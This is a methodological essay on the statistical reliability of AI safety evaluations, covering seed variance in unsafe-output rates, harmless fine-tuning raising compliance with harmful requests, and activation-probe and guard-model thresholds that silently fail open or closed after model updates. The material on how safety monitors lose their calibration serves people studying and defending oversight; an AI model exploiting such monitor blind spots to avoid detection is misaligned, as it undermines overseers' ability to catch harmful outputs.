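Larsen's models were each trained once, so his data cannot show what retraining would do. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) varied both the training seed and the generation seed. They trained one version of a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on about 8 million images, 1.2% of which the classifier LlavaGuard had labelled unsafe, and a second version on the same collection without those images. They trained each version with five seeds, and every trained model generated 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds, mostly from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. LlavaGuard scored the images. These are the unsafe rates, in percent, for the filtered version.

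| Training seed | Gen. 42 | Gen. 137 | Gen. 314 | Gen. 789 | Gen. 1331 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.6 | 11.4 | 19.5 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 17.2 |
| 137 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 19.9 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| 314 | 19.5 | 18.7 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 17.8 | 19.1 |
| 789 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| 1331 | 19.6 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| Average | 17.2 | 16.2 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 17.7 |

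The training seed's contribution to the variation is the sum of the squared distances between the five row averages and the overall average of 17.7, multiplied by five because each row has five cells. This gives 78.6. The same calculation with the column averages gives 33.3 for the generation seed. The squared distances of all 25 cells from the overall average add up to 172.8. The training seed therefore accounts for 78.6/172.8, or 45%, of the variation, and the generation seed for 19%. The remaining 35% is noise, or effects that appear only with particular pairs of seeds.

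Friedrich and colleagues report larger shares of the variance, 54.5% for training and 23.2% for generation. Their figures match a calculation that, for training, divides the variance of the five row averages (3.93) by the variance of the 25 cells (7.20). In a five-by-five table, this method gives shares that are a fifth too high, so if the training seed explained all the variance, its share would be 120%.

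For the unfiltered version, they report 6.1% for training and 49.8% for generation, and the sums of squares give about 6% and 40%. The 6% is not evidence of a training effect, because row averages differ by chance, and the unexplained scatter alone would be expected to give the training seed about 14%.

The exact percentages are not very reliable because, in both versions, the first row of the published table repeats the first column number for number, which looks like a copying error. Without that row, the training share is 62% for the filtered version and 7% for the unfiltered one. Without the column, the share is still higher for the filtered version, at 34% compared with 11%.

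The rate for the model with training seed 137 also differs oddly between two generation seeds, going from 13.6% to 19.9%. With 10,000 images, sampling variation should move the rate by only about 0.4 points. The images in one cell may share some random input, which would keep the variation from averaging out, but the paper gives no explanation.

The evidence that filtering lowers the unsafe rate is stronger. All 25 rates for the unfiltered version lie between 20.6% and 22.9%, above the highest filtered rate of 20.1%. The size of the reduction is less certain. When both versions use the same training seed and rates are averaged over generation seeds, it ranges from 2.5 to 7.1 percentage points. It also depends on the classifier. In the main run, the unsafe rate is 16.6% with filtering and 20.6% without it when measured by LlavaGuard, but 9.2% and 11.0% when measured by Llama Guard 3.

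### Why one kind of seed can't replace the other

If the researchers had trained the filtered version once, with seed 1331, and repeated only the generation, the five rates would have run from 18.7% to 20.1%, with a 95% interval of about 18.6% to 20.0%. That interval excludes 17.7%, the average over all five training seeds, and is far from the 14.5% that seed 137 gives. More generation seeds would narrow the interval, but it would still describe only one trained model.

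Repeating only the training can also mislead. With generation seed 314, the five training runs range from 18.8% to 20.1%, so the training seed appears to matter little. With generation seed 137, the same five models range from 11.4% to 18.9%.

*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a similar experiment on image quality, with 25 training seeds and ten generation seeds for each. FID measures how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. Retraining the model changed FID 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model did. Drawing ten times as many sets from one model cuts the generation noise by a factor of √10 but doesn't reduce the differences between training runs. For the unfiltered model in *No Safe Dose*, generation mattered more than training, so a study can't assume in advance which source of variation will be larger.

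Two training runs give only weak evidence of how much results vary between seeds. In a separate experiment, Friedrich and colleagues found that a second training seed reproduced the unsafe rates of three versions within 0.4 points. In the table above, only one of the ten possible pairs of training seeds agrees that closely on average.

### Safety scores after harmless fine-tuning

Most developers never train a model from scratch, but many fine-tune one, and fine-tuning also uses a random seed. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model comply with more harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how repeatable this effect is. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination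 of model and dataset and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. A fixed classifier, a fine-tuned Mistral model run at temperature zero, judged whether the responses fulfilled 440 unsafe requests.

Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of fulfilled requests in every combination, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the share was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

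When the fine-tuned models answered at temperature zero, nearly all the variation came from the training seed. At temperature 0.7, their word choice was also random, so the spread across the five models combines both sources. Fraser and colleagues also generated responses five times from the original models and from one fine-tuned model of each kind. The fine-tuned models generally varied more, so a noise estimate from the original model may be too low for the fine-tuned version. But because they didn't repeat the generation for every training seed, their data can't be used to calculate how much of the variation came from each source, as the five-by-five design allows.

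On average, the fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single model might have concluded the opposite.

### A repeatability check that repeats only generation

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, make models safer without training them by finding the parts that seem to recognize harmful requests and produce refusals, then multiplying the weights of those parts by fixed factors. To check that the gain wasn't due to chance, they evaluated six original and edited models with five generation seeds and 100 adversarial prompts, using Llama Guard as the fixed detector. The first two numeric columns give the average percentage of safe responses and its standard deviation. The last column gives single-run results, before and after editing, on prompts rebuilt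 to target the edited model.

| Model | Original, 5 seeds | Edited, 5 seeds | Rebuilt prompts, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.2 ± 2.8 | 99.4 ± 0.8 | 77 → 98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8 ± 1.8 | 95.4 ± 1.4 | 53 → 87 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.8 ± 4.8 | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 36 → 62 |
| Guanaco 7B | 13.0 ± 2.7 | 53.8 ± 3.6 | 10 → 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 ± 3.2 | 93.4 ± 1.4 | 30 → 70 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.6 ± 2.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 53 → 89 |

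Chu and colleagues conclude that the improvement is "a genuine and repeatable safety property of the intervention". The smallest gain is 19 points, so random variation in generation can't explain it. But all five seeds test the same edited weights, so they show a narrower kind of repeatability than the quotation suggests. Changing the prompts, as in the last column, matters far more than changing the seed. It cuts the gain from 41 points to 8 for Guanaco and from 50 to 26 for Mistral.

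Choosing which parts to strengthen is the step most like retraining, and it relies on 51 pairs of prompts. Chu and colleagues repeated this step five times with 80% of the pairs and found that the choices mostly overlapped. However, they compared only the chosen parts, not the safety of the resulting edited models. They also couldn't test other training runs of the six models, since each is a single released version.

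They also suggest that seed noise of up to 4.8 points explains small disagreements between their single-run results, but that figure comes from the original Mistral. The edited Mistral has a deviation of 0.6 yet scores 87% in one of their comparisons and 95% in another, so something other than the generation seed probably changed.

*DACE* (2026), which describes a safety-training method of the same name, does repeat the training. It compares the method with an earlier one, MAGIC, using three training seeds for each. The main safety margins are 10 to 100 times larger than the spread between seeds. On compliance with benign requests and on instruction following, the two methods differ only within the noise. The repeats cover only one base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and most of the other results come from single runs.

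### When to reuse outputs and when to regenerate them

Running both detectors on the same saved set of outputs keeps the lift a paired difference, and the outputs need labelling only once. For probes, the saved set should include the hidden states. If the claim is about the whole system's safety, the outputs have to be generated again, because their variation is part of what users will experience.

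| Claim | Keep fixed | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| This detector is better than that one on this model's outputs | Saved outputs and both detectors | Nothing; resample the test items |
| This way of training detectors is better | Saved outputs | Detector training |
| This model with this detector is safer | Model and detector weights | Generation |
| This way of training models makes them safer | Detector | Model training, with several generations from each trained model |

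One saved set can happen to suit one of the detectors. Saving three or five sets, each from a different generation seed, guards against this as long as both detectors judge all of them. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so treating 600 prompts with three responses each as 1,800 separate items would usually make the interval too narrow. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), which compares methods for making generated text safer, handles this by drawing prompts at random and keeping each prompt's responses from all three generation seeds together. It also matches prompts and seeds between the methods it compares.

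If a detector changes what the model does next, such as by stopping an agent halfway through a task or making the model rewrite its answer, the later text depends on which detector was running. Saved outputs are then not enough, and each detector needs its own runs from the same starting prompts, with several generation seeds.

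## Does a result still hold when the monitored model is updated?

An activation probe can fail after the monitored model is updated, even if the probe is unchanged. Its ranking of prompts usually holds up fairly well, but its old threshold often no longer works. In the most extreme case described below, the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. A lift measured on one model version may therefore grow, shrink or reverse on the next, and AUROC alone may not show this.

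### How an unchanged probe can fail

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, plus a constant. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the weights are 2 and 1, the constant is zero, and the probe flags scores of 1.5 or more. A benign prompt with the hidden state (0.3, 0.5) scores 1.1 and passes. If an updated model computes (0.6, 0.5) for the same prompt, the score rises to 1.7 and the probe flags it, even though the weights and threshold haven't changed.

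Some changes in the hidden state don't affect the score. For example, adding 0.1 to the first number and subtracting 0.2 from the second leaves the score at 1.1, because the effects cancel. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so an update can change them a lot without affecting the score. It can also raise nearly every score by changing them slightly in a particular direction.

### What a shift does to a 1% threshold

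Suppose that the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.826 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of benign prompts exceed it. If the update raises every score by 1.3, the threshold is only 1.026 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false-positive rate is about 15%.

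The table adds harmful prompts whose scores have the same spread and a mean of 2.

| Change in every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Up 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |
| Up 1.3 | 15% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Down 0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.92 |

The probe flags more of both kinds of prompt, or fewer of both, but AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores.

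An update can also change the spread of the benign scores. If their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2 and the mean stays at 0, the false-positive rate rises to 2.6%. If the mean also rises by 0.5, the rate reaches 6.4%. If the standard deviation instead shrinks to 0.8, the same rise in the mean gives a rate of 1.1%, so the two changes almost cancel. AUROC can again stay the same, since multiplying every score by 1.2 and adding 0.5 preserves their order.

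The relative change also depends on the target rate. With a 5% target, the threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and a shift of 0.5 standard deviations raises the rate to 12.6%, or 2.5 times the target. With the 1% target, the same shift raises the rate to 3.4 times the target.

### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens to a probe and its threshold when the underlying model is replaced. They used 16 pairs of publicly released models with up to 9 billion parameters, each a version before and after an update. They also tested two of the pairs on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total.

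For each case, they trained a logistic-regression probe on the hidden states of the older version, using five seeds. The seed controlled which 3,200 of 4,000 labelled prompts the probe learned from. They chose the layer with the best AUROC on held-out prompts and set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. Then they ran the newer version on the same test prompts and applied the old probe and threshold to its hidden states. To make the results depend less on any one set of benign prompts, they split those prompts 1,000 different ways into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it, and averaged the results.

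They counted a threshold as broken if the false-positive rate at least doubled after the update (the probe "fails closed") or fell to half or less (it "fails open"). The threshold broke in eight of the nine cases in the first group of updates and three of the nine in the second. The table shows seven of these 18 cases. The ratio is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it.

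| Update | False-positive ratio | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
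| OLMo 2 7B, next training stage | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first four rows use the Aegis 2.0 dataset and the last three use WildGuardMix. In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average of 1,000 ratios, so it differs from 15.12/1.01.) This case closely resembles the 1.3-deviation shift in the invented example. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in either direction among the 18 cases.

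In the last row, the probe almost stopped raising false alarms but missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful prompts. An operator who monitored only false alarms would have taken this for an improvement. The probe failed open in only this one of the 18 cases, which is too few to estimate reliably how often that happens.

Four of the ten cases that failed closed are borderline, because the middle 95% of their 1,000 ratios includes values below 2. Shire and Kim also chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores. However, the largest changes are well beyond any reasonable cut-off, and hardware does not explain them. When they ran one model with the same weights on two types of graphics processor, the ratio stayed within 0.3% of 1. The problem also occurs when a small neural network replaces the linear probe, with the rate at least doubling in seven of the first group's nine cases.

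The threshold broke in six of the 18 cases with a 5% target, compared with 11 with a 1% target. The ratio for the first row fell from 17.4 to 5.2, as expected from the arithmetic above. Five moderate cases, with ratios between 2.1 and 3.2 at the 1% target, fell below 2.

### Why eight of nine and three of nine are not comparable

These results don't support the conclusion that turning a base model into an assistant breaks thresholds while later updates are mostly harmless, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. Every update in the first group starts from a base model, and Shire and Kim gave both versions the raw prompt. Nearly all the models in the second group are already fine-tuned, and they received each prompt in the chat format they were released with. The first group mostly uses Aegis 2.0, while the second uses only WildGuardMix. Shire and Kim also chose the second group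 by a rule they had written before any of its scores existed, but no written rule survives for the first.

Three of the second group's updates also changed the prompt format. For example, the newer Llama release adds a default system message. Two of those three are the only cases in the group that failed closed. When Shire and Kim applied the probe to the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, one of the two failed open and the other stayed within the limits, although the layer and the probe's settings also changed in that analysis. The "version" of a deployed probe should therefore include the chat format, the system message and the position where the probe reads the hidden state.

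In a more controlled comparison, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and separately on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, for the same number of steps. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with the general data and 21 times the target with the safety data. This may be because safety training moves the hidden states of benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They trained only once on each dataset, so these results don't measure variation between fine-tuning seeds.

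### Checking and re-setting the threshold without new labels

An operator who has kept the benign prompts used to set the threshold can run them through the updated model and count the flags. Shire and Kim also tested an estimate based only on the mean and standard deviation of those prompts' scores:

estimated ratio = tail((*T* − new mean) / new deviation) ÷ tail((*T* − old mean) / old deviation)

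Here *T* is the threshold and tail(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. If the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the estimate is 6.4% / 1.0% = 6.4. An estimate of at least 2 or at most 0.5 raises an alarm.

They compared this check with several others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group.

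| Check after the update | Broken thresholds detected | Sound thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop in AUROC, or AUROC below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated ratio | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting flags on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for a change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting flags works about as well as the formula and is easier to explain, so most operators can use that instead. The AUROC check misses almost everything because AUROC rarely changes much.

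Changes in the mean and standard deviation of the scores also explain most of the change in the false-positive rate. In 63 combinations from the second group, shifting and rescaling the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation reproduced the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, while shifting alone did so in 73%. In the 22 cases where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the figures were 77% and 41%, so correcting for the mean alone would often be wrong.

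If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can set a new threshold from the new scores of the same benign prompts. In all nine cases of the first group, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it doesn't restore the old true-positive rate. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, detection of harmful prompts rose from 39.6% before the update to 79.1% with the frozen threshold. With the new threshold it was 35.1%, so the apparent doubling came entirely from flagging more prompts.

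The stored prompts must resemble the traffic for which the operator chose the target. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts was only 1.17 times its old value. But on XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that use alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probe flagged 2.18 times as many prompts as before.

### When the ranking suffers too

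*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports larger losses in AUROC. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated each model in up to twelve ways and applied the same probes without retraining them. The tests covered all four tasks at six layers with five seeds, each seed using its own subset of the training examples. The 2,520 results are far from independent because they come from only 21 combinations of model and update.

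Some of the updates were quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, or with QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of results that fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% |

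Averaged over all updates, the task mattered as much as the method. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the results for personal information but 8% of those for requests to refuse. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC loss was 0.024, while the median true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Resetting the threshold cannot repair this second loss, because Duan had already held the false-positive rate constant.

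Shire and Kim saw much smaller AUROC losses than Duan after LoRA fine-tuning, with a median of about 0.009, and they say the difference is unexplained. The choice of layer may account for part of it, since they used the best layer for each model, whereas Duan pooled six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim's probes lost up to 0.106 after the public updates. The models, datasets and amounts of training data also differed.

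Both studies found that the information usually survives an update. In a sample of 42 results, Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. He also tried "realignment", which needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitted a formula that converts the new hidden states back into the old ones, so that the original probe could be used on them. In a smaller test, realignment repaired all 111 damaged results, counting a result as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or its AUROC exceeded 0.70.

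That standard applies to ranking, however. When Shire and Kim tried two forms of realignment and kept the old threshold, one left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and the other did so in 13 of 27. An operator who realigns a probe still has to check its threshold.

Tsatsos (2026) reports a more favourable result for ranking in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Measuring how much the hidden states changed is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe. On another test set, the probes flagged 29% to 42%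 of benign prompts that sound harmful, so good transfer doesn't show that the original probe was good.

### Why the first fine-tuning stage often matters most

Researchers can study the training stages of the open OLMo models separately, because the developers released a version after each one. The base model goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training, which favours the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes trained on versions from different stages to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The probe directions of the post-trained versions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, or angles below 4°. The base model's direction differed from theirs by about 44° at 7 billion parameters and 34° at 32 billion.

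*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a non-safety probe on OLMo 2. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. In Shire and Kim's experiments, OLMo 2's false-positive rate rose almost sixfold at the same stage and by 5% to 6% at each later one, although the prompt format also changed at the first stage. Shire and Kim also describe two anonymous manuscripts on OLMo 3 with compatible findings. In one, most of the gap between a frozen and a retrained probe appeared after supervised fine-tuning. In the other, rankings held but a 5% threshold drifted, though less when the starting model was already post-trained.

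These results concern stages of a single training process. A new release can involve a different base model or configuration, so a later version number doesn't guarantee a small change. For example, in the update from v0.1 to v0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, which halved the true-positive rate, the developer also changed how the model represents word positions and removed a limit on how much preceding text each layer could use.

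Post-training doesn't seem to make harmful content harder to detect in general. On a truth-detection task, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports lower error for probes trained on OLMo 3's post-trained versions than for those trained on its base model, regardless of the number of training labels. Shire and Kim's retrained probes also had slightly higher AUROC after every base-to-instruct update they analysed this way.

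### What simulated drift can and cannot tell

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reach a much bleaker conclusion. They trained a logistic regression probe to recognize toxic comments from a model's hidden states, each scaled to length 1. They then added random noise to the hidden states of the test comments, rather than updating the model. AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. The probe's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Average confidence is therefore not a safe way to monitor a probe.

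The experiment is weaker evidence of how often real updates cause such a collapse. Sahoo and colleagues warn that the drift they introduced may not resemble the drift from real updates. Adding independent noise to each comment scrambles the ranking directly, whereas an update applies the same new weights to every prompt and tends to move similar prompts in similar ways.

The noise was also much larger than the rotation of about 1° given in the paper. By the paper's formula, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 applies to each of 896 dimensions, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. Adding that to a vector of length 1 rotates it by about 31°. In the study by Tsatsos, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's text moved the hidden states of individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38° but hardly changed the probes' AUROC on XSTest, so the structure of a change evidently matters more than its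 size.

Sahoo and colleagues also report a similar collapse in AUROC when they add one fixed vector to every hidden state. This is hard to reconcile with how AUROC is calculated, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the vector shifts every score by the same amount, so the order should stay the same, apart from a small effect of rescaling to length 1.

They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic content about 20% harder to separate. But they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, so model size could explain the difference. They used a single seed, 42. The comparisons within OLMo 3, which keep model size constant, suggest the opposite effect.

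### How to test a lift on several versions

The studies above test one probe before and after an update, but a lift is a difference in performance between two detectors, and an update may affect them differently. If a probe is compared with a guard model that reads only the user's prompt, updating the monitored model changes the probe's scores but not the guard model's. The paired comparison therefore has to be repeated on each version with the same test prompts.

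In this invented example, the baseline is a guard model that reads prompts and detects 60% of harmful ones at a 1% false-positive rate on every version of the monitored model. The candidate is a probe trained on version A. The lifts are in percentage points of true-positive rate.

| Version | Probe's false-positive rate, frozen threshold | Lift, frozen | Lift, re-set to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
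| A | 1.0% | +10 | +10 |
| B | 4.0% | +25 | +8 |
| C | 0.2% | −16 | +6 |
| D | 1.1% | −2 | −3 |

With frozen thresholds, the lift shows what users would experience if the operator updated the model and did nothing else. A report of this lift should include the false-positive rate, because the +25 on version B comes with four times as many false alarms. Re-setting the thresholds gives both detectors the same false-positive rate again, so the lift then shows whether the probe still separates harmful from benign prompts better than the baseline.

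The two columns together show whether the threshold or the probe itself needs fixing. On versions B and C, the probe still beats the baseline and needs only a new threshold. On version D, the threshold hardly moved but the probe no longer beats the baseline, so the operator would have to realign or retrain the probe, or use the baseline. A claim that the training method is better, and not just this particular probe, needs another column in which both detectors are retrained on each version with several seeds. Picking the best saved checkpoint separately for each version would favour whichever detector has more checkpoints to choose from.

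Certain details have to stay constant or appear in the report:

- the exact release of each model, with its chat format and system message;
- the benign prompts used to re-set both thresholds, kept separate from the test prompts;
- the layer and token positions the probe reads.

If the detectors judge responses instead of prompts, each version has to generate new ones, and someone has to label them again.

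### Why the average over versions can mislead

The re-set lifts in the example average 5.25 points, but this average doesn't show that the candidate is worse on one version. It also depends on which versions the researcher included. Two more releases almost identical to A, each with a lift of 10 points, would raise the average to 6.8 without adding much evidence.

Researchers can draw as many training seeds as they need at random from the same process, but model versions are few and are chosen because they are public, popular or small enough to run. Many versions also descend from one another. Shire and Kim warn that intervals pooled over their updates may not reach 95% coverage because the updates share models. A confidence interval around the average for this year's versions would also not describe what to expect from next year's release, because that release is not a random draw from this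 year's list.

A researcher can avoid claiming more than they tested by listing the lift for every tested version by name and marking the worst. Each lift needs its own confidence interval, computed from the test items, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is low partly by chance. In the example, the measured lift of −3 might be consistent with a small positive true lift. An untested version could still have a lower lift than the worst tested one, so an operator who knows which version comes next should test that version.

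### When the classifier itself gets a new version

Updating the monitored model can change the share of unsafe responses among those a guard model judges. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's share of unsafe answers to SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, fell overall from 39.0% for the base model to 3.9% for the final instruct version, although preference training raised it again.

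Suppose a guard model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% on both the base model and the final version. It would correctly flag 312 of the 390 unsafe responses among 1,000 from the base model and wrongly flag about 30 safe ones, a precision of 91%. It would correctly flag 31 of the 39 unsafe responses among 1,000 from the final version and wrongly flag 48 safe ones, a precision of 39%. One detector's lift over another in precision or F1 could therefore change greatly even if both detectors kept the same true-positive and false-positive rates. The true-positive rate would also be much less certain for the final version, because it would be estimated from only 39 unsafe responses.

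Guard models are updated too, so the name of the baseline should include its release. In the Granite Guardian results mentioned earlier, Llama Guard 3's detection rate was about 8 percentage points higher than Llama Guard 2's at the same false-positive rate. A candidate with a detection rate between the two would have a positive lift over Llama Guard 2 and a negative lift over Llama Guard 3.

A new release may also use different definitions of harm. Shire and Kim left successive Llama Guard releases out of their main comparison because the list of hazard categories had changed along with the model. Some verdicts then differ because the policy differs, so a fair comparison should either use labels that follow one written policy or include only the categories the releases share. Thresholds need the same care as they do with probes. Shire and Kim describe a method by Berlin for security detectors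 that uses benign examples to recalibrate the scores at every release, so that a chosen threshold keeps its false-positive rate.

Hosted classifiers, which run on a provider's servers, are harder to control because the provider may change the weights, categories or cut-off without the researcher knowing. Where the provider offers a dated version, the researcher should use it and record its identifier. Otherwise, the researcher should run both detectors on the test items within the same few days and save every score and verdict with its date. Sending a fixed set of prompts each week can reveal a change, provided the researcher first measures how often verdicts differ when the same prompt is sent twice. Once a provider withdraws a version, nobody can repeat the comparison, and the saved verdicts are the only evidence for the lift.

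## What happens to a lift when the best seed or checkpoint is picked?

Picking the best of several runs can create a lift between two equally good training methods. For example, if AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.008 for both methods, the best of five candidate runs beats a single baseline run by about 0.009 on average. Picking a run is a legitimate part of a method if the researcher uses validation data for it, gives the baseline the same number of tries and reports that number. Picking on the test data biases the result, because the researcher then reports the same score they used to choose the run.

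### How much the best run gains by luck

Suppose the scores of a detector's runs follow a normal distribution. The chance that one run scores less than *z* standard deviations above the mean is Φ(*z*), so the chance that all *n* runs do is Φ(*z*)ⁿ. The expected score of the best run, in standard deviations above the mean, is then

expected best = ∫ *z* · *n* · φ(*z*) · Φ(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*

where φ is the normal density. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, give values of 1.163 for five runs and 1.539 for ten. For 100 runs, the integral is about 2.51. The table assumes that the candidate and the baseline are equally good and that AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.008.

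| Candidate runs | Expected best, in standard deviations | Expected lift over one baseline run | Chance of a positive lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.009 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.012 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.020 | 99% |

The last column can be calculated without an integral. With five candidate runs and one baseline run, each of the six is equally likely to be the best, so the best candidate run beats the baseline five times in six.

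Picking the best run yields a larger gain on metrics that vary more. In PIDS-Bench, DistilBERT's false-positive rate on harmless security-related prompts averaged 47.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The lowest of five such runs would average about 47.0 − 1.16 × 8.2 = 37.5%. That is slightly below DeBERTa-v3's average of 38.3%, so reporting only that run would hide DistilBERT's disadvantage of almost 9 points.

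Bajgar and colleagues trained an image classifier 74 times with the same settings. The middle half of its accuracies spanned 0.98 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.73 points if the results are normally distributed. The best of five runs would then score about 0.84 points above the average. The median gap between successive published results on the same dataset was 0.86 points, so picking the best of five runs could produce a typical published improvement by luck.

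### Picking on test data or on validation data

A run that scores highest on the test set may be better than the others, or it may happen to suit those test items. Only the first advantage remains on new items. If half the variance between runs comes from real differences and half from the choice of test items, about 0.005 of the 0.009 gain would remain. Even that 0.005 would not be a fair lift over a baseline that was run only once.

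If the researcher picks the run on validation data and then tests it once, its test score is an unbiased estimate of how that trained detector performs on similar data. Bajgar and colleagues give a formula for the expected result when the validation and test scores are jointly normal:

expected test score = average test score + ρ × test deviation × expected best

ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores across runs. When only the seed changed, Bajgar and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.10 for the image classifier and 0.18 for a reading-comprehension model. With correlations that low, picking the best of five seeds would raise the expected AUROC in the example by 0.001 to 0.002. When they also varied the reading model's training settings at random, the correlation rose to 0.83, and picking the best of five raised the expected test accuracy from 61.3% to 63.3%.

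An untouched test set is enough to support a claim that one particular trained detector is better. If the claim is about the training method, it has to include the selection step, because "train five and keep the best on validation data" is a different method from "train once". Choosing a threshold on validation data is also part of the method, though PIDS-Bench reports unstable thresholds, so the choice may be close to arbitrary.

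### Giving the baseline the same number of tries

Even selection on validation data favours the detector with more tries, especially if the researcher varies the training settings as well as the seed. Every variant considered counts as a try, including each learning rate, layer and prompt wording. With a prompted classifier, researchers try different instructions instead of retraining. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their original prompt and kept the original because none lowered both error rates.

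If the candidate and the baseline already have different numbers of runs, the researcher can estimate the best-of-*n* result for both with the same *n*. Bajgar and colleagues rank a detector's *m* runs from worst to best on validation data, then take a weighted average of their test scores, in which the run ranked *j* has the weight (*j*/*m*)ⁿ − ((*j* − 1)/*m*)ⁿ. If the candidate has ten runs and the baseline has five, *n* could be 5. The candidate's best run on validation data would then have a weight of 41%, the next 26% and the third 16%.

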